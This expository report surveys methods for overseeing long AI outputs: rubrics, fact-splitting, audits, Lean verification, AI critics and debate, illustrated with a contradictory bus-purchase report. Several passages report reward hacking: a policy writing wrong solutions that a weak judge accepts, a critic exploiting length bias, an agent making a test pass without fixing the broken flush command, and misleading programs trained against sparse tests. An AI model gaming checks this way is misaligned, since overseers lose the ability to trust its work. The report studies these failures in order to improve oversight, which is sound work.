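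The objection is most convincing for tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem, RLHF worked as intended. Their misleading programs came from a reward based on only two of those tests. Tests can therefore miss errors too, and for any error that no test covers, $d_i$ is zero and the reward does not discourage it. People still write many of the tests, or decide which ones are good enough, so they have to anticipate errors instead of noticing them afterwards.

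Rubrics move human judgment in the same way. A rubric for the bus report might award points for stating how many buses the depot can charge and for recommending how many to buy. The contradictory report would earn points for both, and would lose points only if the rubric's author had thought to require that the second number not exceed the first. A good rubric can direct graders to problems they would otherwise miss, much as direct questions helped readers of short stories, but it depends on how well its author guessed what might go wrong.

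The lawyers' results show that a rubric can add little. When they compared two outputs directly, they picked the one that the researchers had intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favored it only 54.2% of the time, although legal experts had written the rubrics. The two outputs got the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. The direct comparisons benefited from the lawyers' preference for length, so the real gap is probably smaller. Yang and colleagues also tested only one set of rubrics, and others might work better. They note that researchers who study training with rubrics often assume that a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. It is unclear whether this holds in fields where experts disagree about the right answer.

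AI graders can read every word of a long output at low cost, which directly addresses the shortage of time, but they may not favor the same qualities that people do. All eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tested were also better at comparing legal outputs than at scoring them with rubrics. But the quality rankings from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correlated only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, averaging 0.20 for rubrics and 0.38 for comparisons. These correlations are imprecise because each task had only three quality levels to rank.

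Developers still use human judgments to check or correct AI graders. Wen, Lou and colleagues had people label answers to 3,260 prompts and GPT-4o label answers to 27,861. A reward model trained on the human set scored 0.647 on their benchmark, compared with 0.549 for one trained on the AI set. The benchmark consisted of human judgments, which gave the human set an advantage, but the human set also did better on a separate English benchmark. The researchers then used a reward model trained on the human labels to filter the AI labels, which raised the AI set's score to 0.632. The small set of human labels therefore helped decide which of some 330,000 AI comparisons to keep. If the annotators had all overlooked one kind of error, the filter could have passed that blind spot on to the AI set.

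## Reducing what has to be read

Because longer outputs take more work to read carefully, developers have also tried to reduce how much each person reads. They can divide a long output among several people, check only part of it, or leave some of the checking to a computer.

### Summarizing a book without reading it

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made an early and ambitious attempt to divide the task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly fiction, that averaged over 100,000 words. A rater would normally have to read a book before judging a summary of it, which the researchers estimated would make each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

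A simple program cuts a book into short passages, and a model summarizes each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups, and the model summarizes each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, so three rounds of summarizing summaries are enough for a book of several hundred thousand words.

At every level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, either a passage of the book or a series of earlier summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the summarizer. Anyone who doubted a statement in the final summary could often trace it back through the levels to the original passage.

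To test the result, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. These readers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7 and over 15% a score of 5, but on average the model did much worse than human writers. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the individual steps, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. Raters could therefore approve nearly every step and still end up with a poor summary.

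Some mistakes could not be detected from a single passage. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Given only that passage, the model described a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage might well have agreed. Wu and colleagues expect similar errors with mystery novels, where a detail's importance may become clear only later, and with feelings that build up through hints too small to include in a chapter summary.

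The bus report has the same weakness. Any summary would keep the recommendation to buy 65 buses, but the limit of 40 is one line in a paragraph about wiring. If the summary of section 2 leaves it out, a rater who reads only the summaries will miss the contradiction. Wu and colleagues gave the model its earlier summaries along with each new passage, which helps only if those summaries kept the relevant fact. Their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel, but human raters read no faster than they did in 2021.

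### Checking one claim at a time

Evaluators of factual writing often divide it much more finely. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks every fact against a source such as Wikipedia. A text's score is the share of its facts that the source supports. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by saying less. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, the method also assumes that all facts are equally important and that the source never conflicts with itself. If the bus report contains 300 facts and only the number of buses to buy is wrong, it still scores 99.7%.

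Dividing a long text into separate claims still leaves a lot of work. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that a long response usually contains hundreds of atomic facts, and a common automatic method takes five steps to check each one, from rewriting the fact so that it makes sense alone to searching the web and reaching a verdict. People are even slower, and in the pilot for *DeepFact*, a single difficult claim from a research report could take hours to settle.

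It also does not make the work easy. The specialists in that study judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so somebody who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. They worked in their own fields, judged one sentence at a time, and knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

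A more basic problem is that a text can be false as a whole even when each fact in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers built 1,303 sets of such summaries from books and television scripts, then measured how often an automatic checker scored a true summary above a reordered one. *FActScore*, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, did so 50.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read the whole summary and source. Methods that split the text into sentences instead of atomic facts reached 52% to 57%. These are old, small models, and current ones would probably do better with the whole text.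 A stronger model wouldn't help *FActScore* much, because splitting a summary into atomic facts removes the order of events before the checking starts.

Newer methods try to keep more of the context. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) cuts a report into segments and gives its checker the whole segment containing each statement. *TriQua* (2026) gives a model the original question and the surrounding text when it splits a passage into facts. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how much a sentence would gain from splitting, for example because verifying it means chaining two facts together.

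The automatic checker in *DeepFact* reads the entire report before verifying a claim. It judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best older claim-splitting tool, although it also searched more thoroughly for evidence. At $1.16 per claim, checking all 600 sentences of the bus report would cost about $700. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to about $126 and the accuracy to 76.3%. However, the checker compares claims with outside literature, and the number of buses this depot can charge is not in any published source.

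### Conflicts that cross a boundary

The cost of dividing a text can be calculated. The 600 sentences of the bus report form 179,700 pairs. If ten people each read 60 sentences, each person sees 1,770 pairs, and together they see

$$10 \times \frac{60 \times 59}{2} = 17{,}700$$

Together, the raters have read every word of the report but have seen under 10% of the pairs. A single rater who read a random half of the report would see about 25% of them. Dividing the report among raters therefore works well for finding local errors, but it can find fewer inconsistencies than one person reading half the report.

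The missing 90% matters more when conflicting passages are far apart, because they are then more likely to fall into different parts. In the AI-written stories that Li and colleagues studied, the average gap was often between 20% and 30% of the story's length. The table shows how often both passages would fall into the same part, assuming the first is equally likely to start anywhere that leaves room for the gap.

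| Equal parts | All pairs kept | Gap of 5% of the text | Gap of 24% | Gap of 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 68% | 55% |
| 3 | 33% | 89% | 37% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

The conflicting passages are typically 5% of the story's length apart for slips in narrative perspective, 24% for conflicting quantities and 31% for conflicting geography. Dividing a story among ten readers would hide most conflicts over quantities, though not all, because the gaps vary around these averages. The bus report does worse than the table suggests, because its two passages on charging are 7,000 words apart and would go to different readers even if only two people shared the reading.

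Overlapping the parts by a paragraph or two helps readers catch conflicts only near a boundary. To cover every pair, the city could have people read the ten parts two at a time in all 45 combinations, but they would read 5,400 sentences in total, nine times the length of the report.

### Fact lists and continuity records

A solution that takes less work is for the readers to share notes. Each reader lists the facts that another section might contradict, such as quantities, dates and names, and where they appear. Someone then sorts the combined list by subject and compares the entries within each subject. If the readers of the bus report list 120 facts, there are 7,140 pairs to compare. Sorting them into ten subjects of 12 facts each reduces that to 660 and puts "40 buses a night" a few lines away from "65 buses".

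When readers list the relevant facts in each section, nobody has to remember section 2 while reading section 9. But the reader of section 2 has to write down a limit stated there before knowing that section 9 will make it important. If readers independently list each relevant fact 80% of the time, they will list both of two conflicting facts only 64% of the time. Telling readers to record every number would help more than telling them to record whatever seems important.

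Software can do the same job. The automated checker from Li and colleagues collects possible conflicts from a story in five passes, one for each category of error, before it compares any of them. *AutoVerifier* (2026) starts from a list of claims, searches the same document for evidence on each and labels that evidence as supporting, contradicting or neutral. It also compares a document's methods with its results. Its overall consistency score is the share of claims that the document's own evidence supports. One fatal conflict would barely change that score, so a reader should look at the individual contradictions.

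A timeline is a fact list sorted by date. If the report has new buses arriving in 2027 and their chargers in 2029, the problem is easy to see when the two events are listed together. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that verifies the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat earlier fact-by-fact methods by over 8%.

Film crews keep continuity records because they shoot scenes out of order. A script supervisor notes and photographs what the actors are wearing, where the props are and which hand holds the glass, so that the crew can match these details in the next shot. Two things about this job would be worth copying. The supervisor makes the record during production, when a mismatch is still easy to fix, and continuity is a main part of the job instead of one item on a rater's long list. Most films still contain continuity mistakes, though some are probably deliberate, because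 an editor may choose the take with the better performance even if the details don't match.

An agent could keep a similar record as it works, listing every important figure and the step it came from. In the run where the agent read a limit of 40 and later typed in 65, the record would show two values for the depot's capacity. But an agent that overlooks the conflict may also fail to record it, so someone would have to check at least some entries against the original tool results.

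### Random audits

Instead of sharing out all the reading, an organization can read a few outputs properly and skip the rest. If the sample is random, the result says something about the outputs that nobody read. Suppose the transport department receives 1,000 reports a year and an auditor reads 60 of them, chosen at random, without finding a serious error. If a share $r$ of all reports contains one and the auditor notices it with probability $d$, the chance of this happening is about

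$$(1 - r\,d)^{60}$$

With a perfect auditor, this drops below 5% once $r$ is about 5%, so the department can be fairly confident that no more than one report in 20 has a serious error. If the auditor notices only half of such errors, the limit rises to about 10%. With the novelists' recall of 13.9%, it is 35%, which is too high to be reassuring. Audits therefore need to be slow and thorough, even if that means doing fewer of them.

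They also need some measure of $d$. *DeepFact* got one by using claims with known answers for a quarter of all items. Without these claims, the specialists' labels would have looked trustworthy, because the specialists were highly confident in them.

An audit measures how common errors are, but it does little to catch a particular one. The report on electric buses has a 6% chance of being in the sample. Audits suit training better, because the same kind of error comes up thousands of times. If auditors read one output in 20, the average penalty for an error is a twentieth of what it would be if they read them all. Developers could compensate by making the penalty 20 times as large, but learning would then depend on a few very large deductions, making the reward signal noisier.

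Partial audits can also work well when the same material comes up again. In *DeepFact*, experts reviewed claims on which an AI checker disagreed with the existing label, in three rounds that each used a stronger checker than the last. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the experts had reviewed only a random share of the disagreements.

| Share of disagreements reviewed | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after three rounds |
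|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 90.9% |

Skipping a quarter of the reviews made very little difference in the end, because a wrong label missed in one round could come up for review in the next. A city that orders its buses next week has only one round of review, so it has no later chance to catch an error before ordering.

### Choosing passages by risk

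Auditors can also concentrate on the passages where an error is most likely or would do the most damage. *DeepFact* did this because its reports contained hundreds of claims and its annotators' attention faded over long sessions. It rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the report's main conclusion would not hold without the claim. In its example, 40% of the sampled claims come from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1.

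Within each level, they favored flagged claims, which are those an AI checker had failed to confirm. If a flagged claim has weight $\rho$ and any other claim has weight 1, a flagged claim is $\rho$ times as likely as an unflagged one to be drawn next. Suppose a level has 50 claims, 10 of them flagged, and $\rho$ is 4. The flagged claims have a total weight of 40, the same as the other 40 claims, so the first claim drawn has a one-half chance of being flagged, compared with one-fifth if all claims had equal weight.

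Risk-based sampling finds more errors per hour if the ratings are good. The AI checker used here was not very good. In a later test, 42% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, though that test included many planted errors. Risk-based sampling is also least likely to catch errors that nobody expects. The recommendation to buy 65 buses would surely get a 5, while the limit of 40 might get a 2 because it looks like a background detail about wiring. Only two of every 40 sampled claims are ones rated 2.

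Unlike a random audit, a risk-based one doesn't directly show how common errors are, because auditors deliberately check riskier claims more often. They can correct for this by giving each error less weight the more likely they were to select that claim. The correction fails for claims with no chance of selection, such as those at level 1. Spending part of the budget on checking claims picked at random from the whole output would solve this, and would also show whether the risk ratings are accurate.

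### Asking specific questions

A rater can also save time by searching the output for the answers to a few questions and skipping the rest. Explicit questions helped readers of short stories use facts they would otherwise have overlooked.

Correct answers to ten questions show only that those ten things are in order. If the questions cover half of the serious errors and the rater answers 90% of the questions correctly, recall is 45%. That would be much better than the novelists' 14%, but 90% may be optimistic for a long text, since people given five minutes to search a 5,000-word story for an answer were right only about half the time.

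The person who has to act on a report is better placed to choose the questions about it than the model that wrote it. A model that chose the questions for its own report could pick the ones it had handled well, without anybody intending this, because training rewards whatever raters approve. A manager about to order 65 buses can ask what the decision depends on, such as whether the depot can charge 65 buses a night, whether the routes are within range and whether the money is available. These questions lead to section 2 even if nobody has read it.

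Evaluators should write such questions before seeing the report, since a fluent text draws attention to the subjects it covers well. In training, the questions should also change from one output to the next. If they stay the same, the model can learn to get the points they cover right and neglect the others, much as Wang and Huang's analysis predicts for anything an evaluation leaves out.

### Proofs checked by computer

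The most extreme reduction in reading comes from mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

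The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a problem in the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem led them to take a different route. Expert readers can overlook a missing condition because they know what the writer meant. Lean checks only what is written, so the proof fails until somebody supplies the condition.

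Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already accepted, however long the proof is. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't have to read the proof, but must still read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

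Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates the difference with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. The opposite mistake, a statement that is too weak, is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it. If $n$ had accidentally been limited to 3 and 4, Lean would accept a correct proof of a far weaker theorem than the reader had in mind.

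Reading a statement can be a lot of work. According to Xena, the statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Reading them at 200 lines an hour, a sensible speed for code review, would take 28 hours. Reading all 43.1 million lines would take over 100 years of full-time work. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right was that the proof had succeeded, presumably because most mistakes would have made the theorem false.

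Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw it beside the paper could easily assume it did. Reading one statement in the code would be enough to see that it doesn't.

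Checking a theorem also doesn't show that the written argument that came with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change an argument while translating it and still reach the same theorem. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in its paper. This mismatch matters much more to readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse its methods than to those who only need the theorem.

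The kernel is software too, and AI agents have become good at finding flaws in it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes the response to two rounds of such discoveries in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can recheck a proof with all of them. One has a proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. A false theorem would have to get past every kernel, which is much less likely than getting past one. Rechecking takes computing power instead of reading time. Xena reports that an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, but that the check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

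Most of the bus report can't be expressed as a theorem, since no formal statement captures whether the city has weighed its passengers' interests fairly. For the charging plan, though, a few lines can state that the number of buses charging on any night must not exceed the depot's capacity. If the report's figures came from a spreadsheet with that rule built in, the plan for 65 buses would fail that check immediately. Someone would still have to read the rule and check that the spreadsheet used the capacity from the survey.

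### What passing tests leave out

Software teams rely much more on tests than on proofs. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a developer might test 20 of them. A proof can cover all of them, but only for the property it states.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security flaws in code that had passed its checks. They gave 150 tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. They used software to scan the passing code for signs of vulnerabilities, then reviewed every case it flagged. They confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code passed its checks but contained a vulnerability. These made up 16.5% of all runs. The share among passing code must be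 at least as high, since the 1,030 runs also include code that failed its checks. It could be higher still if the scan missed flaws.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a command from a user's input and ran it. An attacker could add a second command to the input, and the program would run that too. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but the program still ran a command built from the input. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Of the failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, 48.2% omitted a necessary protection, 30.6% introduced a new vulnerability, and the rest had inadequate protection. Some of the agent systems included an AI reviewer, which had not stopped these failures.

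GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models probably leave out fewer protections. But even with a better model, a test with harmless inputs gives the same result whether or not the program is safe.

A test can cover the right feature and still miss the fault. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory briefly before displaying it, and a "flush" command is supposed to send it out immediately. In Django, one such command did nothing. An agent left the command broken and instead made the program flush automatically every time it wrote something.

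The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. Writing the text had triggered one, so the test passed. The change also caused a new failure with outputs that can write but have no flush function. Another model repaired the command properly and also passed. Gao told the two repairs apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command. This is a small addition to the test, but somebody had to think that the flush might have come from somewhere else.

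## AI critics, debate and automated judges as help for raters

An AI model can point out errors that a rater might not think to check for. In the bus report, for example, a model might point out that section 9 has 65 buses charging each night on a connection that section 2 limits to 40. Researchers call such a comment a critique. The rater can confirm it by reading the two passages, which takes a minute or two however long the report is.

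A critique that points to a specific alleged error lets the rater check it without reading the whole report or remembering section 2 on reaching section 9. Limited attention and memory therefore matter much less. A critique can also supply knowledge the rater lacks, such as how much power a charger draws, but then the rater has to decide whether to believe it. If the critique is vague, for example only calling the charging plan optimistic, the rater still has to search for the error. Confirming one error also doesn't show that the report contains no others.

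### Early critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was similar for summaries that people had written to be misleading. Most of the source texts were under 2,048 tokens and the summaries were a paragraph at most, so raters could easily read everything. The critiques still helped a lot, which fits the finding that readers miss many contradictions even in very short stories.

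Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model. For every ten flaws that unassisted people found, assisted people reported about 15, roughly ten from the model and five of their own. Assisted people may have searched less because they had help, or the model may have pointed out flaws that they would have found anyway.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the researchers saw no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. A warning without an explanation is of limited use for a long output, because the rater still has to find the flaw.

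Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review the programs alone. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers think the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they had gaps in their knowledge and some bugs were difficult.

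The critics also invented bugs, and longer critiques tended to contain more real problems and more invented ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the contractors helped mainly by reducing the number of invented bugs.

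More recent work has looked at how people use such help. In a controlled study of *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for reviewing large numbers of AI-written explanations, people found more faulty explanations than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a possible drawback. In a feasibility study of scientific reviewing, a detailed AI critique covered a lot of evidence but also influenced which issues the human supervisors looked at.

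### A critic inside training

Critics can also help an AI judge whose scores serve as training rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

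The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy then held up instead of falling. This matters for long reports because developers have no correct answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

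The critic needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. A critique can easily explain the conflict in the bus report in 150 words, but covering ten errors in a report would take more.

### Debate over a text the judge has not read

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge picks one. Several experiments have used the same collection of stories as Bowman and colleagues' five-minute task. The debaters have the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debater defends one answer over several rounds. The researchers also swap the answers between the debaters so that neither position has an advantage.

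Suppose the question is whether the depot can charge all the buses the report recommends. One debater quotes section 9, which says it can. The other quotes the limit from section 2. The judge compares the two sentences, and software can confirm that both appear in the report. If either quotation is misleading, the opponent can quote the sentences around it. Debate needs a question to start from, and a rater with a new report may not have one, but "Does this report contradict itself?" would work.

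In the first experiments, as Kenton and colleagues recount, human debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate in debates of one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong with equal probability. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but less accurate as advisers did. This is the best argument for debate, because it suggests that the method could improve as models become more persuasive. Those debaters were people, however, and GPT-4 did worse in that role. The 2024 experiments found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit.

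Results for debate are more mixed when the judge has the same information as the debaters, so part of the benefit seems to come from debaters showing judges text they haven't seen. Debate could therefore help with long outputs, since a rater with five minutes for 9,000 words will also leave much of the text unread.

Newer experiments show that the benefit of debate depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser produced no improvement. Accuracy started low because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief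 about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Presentation can also sway people who haven't read the source. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. Adding jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already moved at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training would similarly select for arguments that win.

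Stronger models may be harder to oversee by any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and model, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger.

### When no single step looks wrong

Critiques and debates both rely on someone being able to point to the error. Suppose a report calculates the total cost of a bus project from 100 smaller estimates. If each estimate looks reasonable, a critic might have good reason to think the total is wrong but be unable to show the judge which estimate is bad.

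*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the obfuscated arguments problem as debate's main way of failing. In this problem, both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither has the computing power to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a mathematical version. One debater splits a claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and finding it would require factoring a number too large to factor. An honest opponent then can't win by naming the false step.

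The proposed solution changes the opponent's job. One model, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of trying to find the false one. As a simplified example, if the estimator thinks that each of 100 necessary estimates has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

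The estimator can therefore give the total a low probability of being correct without locating the mistake. The actual proof is more complicated, and relies on the prover being unable, with limited computing power, to tell where the estimator's probabilities are wrong. A low probability gives a city a reason not to rely on the total, but it is less useful than a critique for correcting the report, because somebody still has to find the mistake.

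When a failure builds up gradually during an agent's work, there may be no false step for a critic to find. The critic would then do better to compare the finished work with the original instructions.

### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Help can make raters more confident without making them more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026, *Confirmation Bias*, AAAI) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer and argument from gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which the same model had written to help them check its answer.

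Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone got 75%, so even after their research, participants did no better than someone who accepted every answer without checking.

Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, although confidence rose less in those cases. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points suggested in the guidance were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

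Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a problem. If a rater thinks there is a probability $p$ that an output contains a serious error, and a search would find it with probability $d$, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If the probability of a conflict is 20% before a search, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 18% at the novelists' recall of 13.9%, but to about 2% at 90% recall. A rater who skims the bus report and finds no conflict should therefore be hardly more confident than before that there is none.

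An earlier experiment by the same researchers had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. They got 69% right, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' study, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both unassisted people and the AI. On general knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the assistant. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer otherwise, which would provide no real oversight of a model that knows more than they do. This pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, which participants couldn't have read in the time available, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

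The main experiment is better evidence about lack of expertise than about length, since checking a surgical claim takes knowledge that most people don't have. The researchers also tested only simple kinds of help from an old model, and say that their results show little about scalable oversight in general.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for combining human and AI raters. Their AI rater judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences, sampling up to 50 verdicts for each. The researchers used the share of verdicts that agreed as the AI's confidence. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people.

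| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on uncertain sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and on people making partly different mistakes, so that they do better than the AI where it is unsure.

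People's accuracy also depended on what the AI showed them, and they did best with search results and quotations but no verdict. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. Showing them arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored the arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the purpose of having raters.

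The best form of help may change over time. As the raters gained experience, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then no longer made a difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

The AI's confident mistakes also limited how much people could help. By a rough calculation from these figures, the AI was wrong about 125 of the sentences on which it was confident. Nobody else checked those, so even perfect human judgment on the 280 sentences left to people would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

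Long outputs make this harder because an AI can report low confidence in a sentence it has judged, but not in a conflict it never noticed. A human rater would see the conflict over charging only if the AI had compared the two passages and was unsure about them.

### How AI judges handle stories

An AI judge can read every sentence and still may not report a contradiction. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (EACL 2026), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues tested models on 25 pairs of short stories. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, and two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

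The models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. The larger Llama model did best, giving coherent stories an average of 6.5 and contradictory ones 4.6, still above the neutral score of 4. The smaller Qwen2.5 model gave both kinds an average of 6.6.

Yet the models' internal activity contained more information than their ratings did. A simple classifier trained on this activity could tell the two versions apart 80–96% of the time at the contradictory sentence, but 60–82% of the time by the end of the story. Human readers show a similar gap when they slow down at a contradiction and then accept it.

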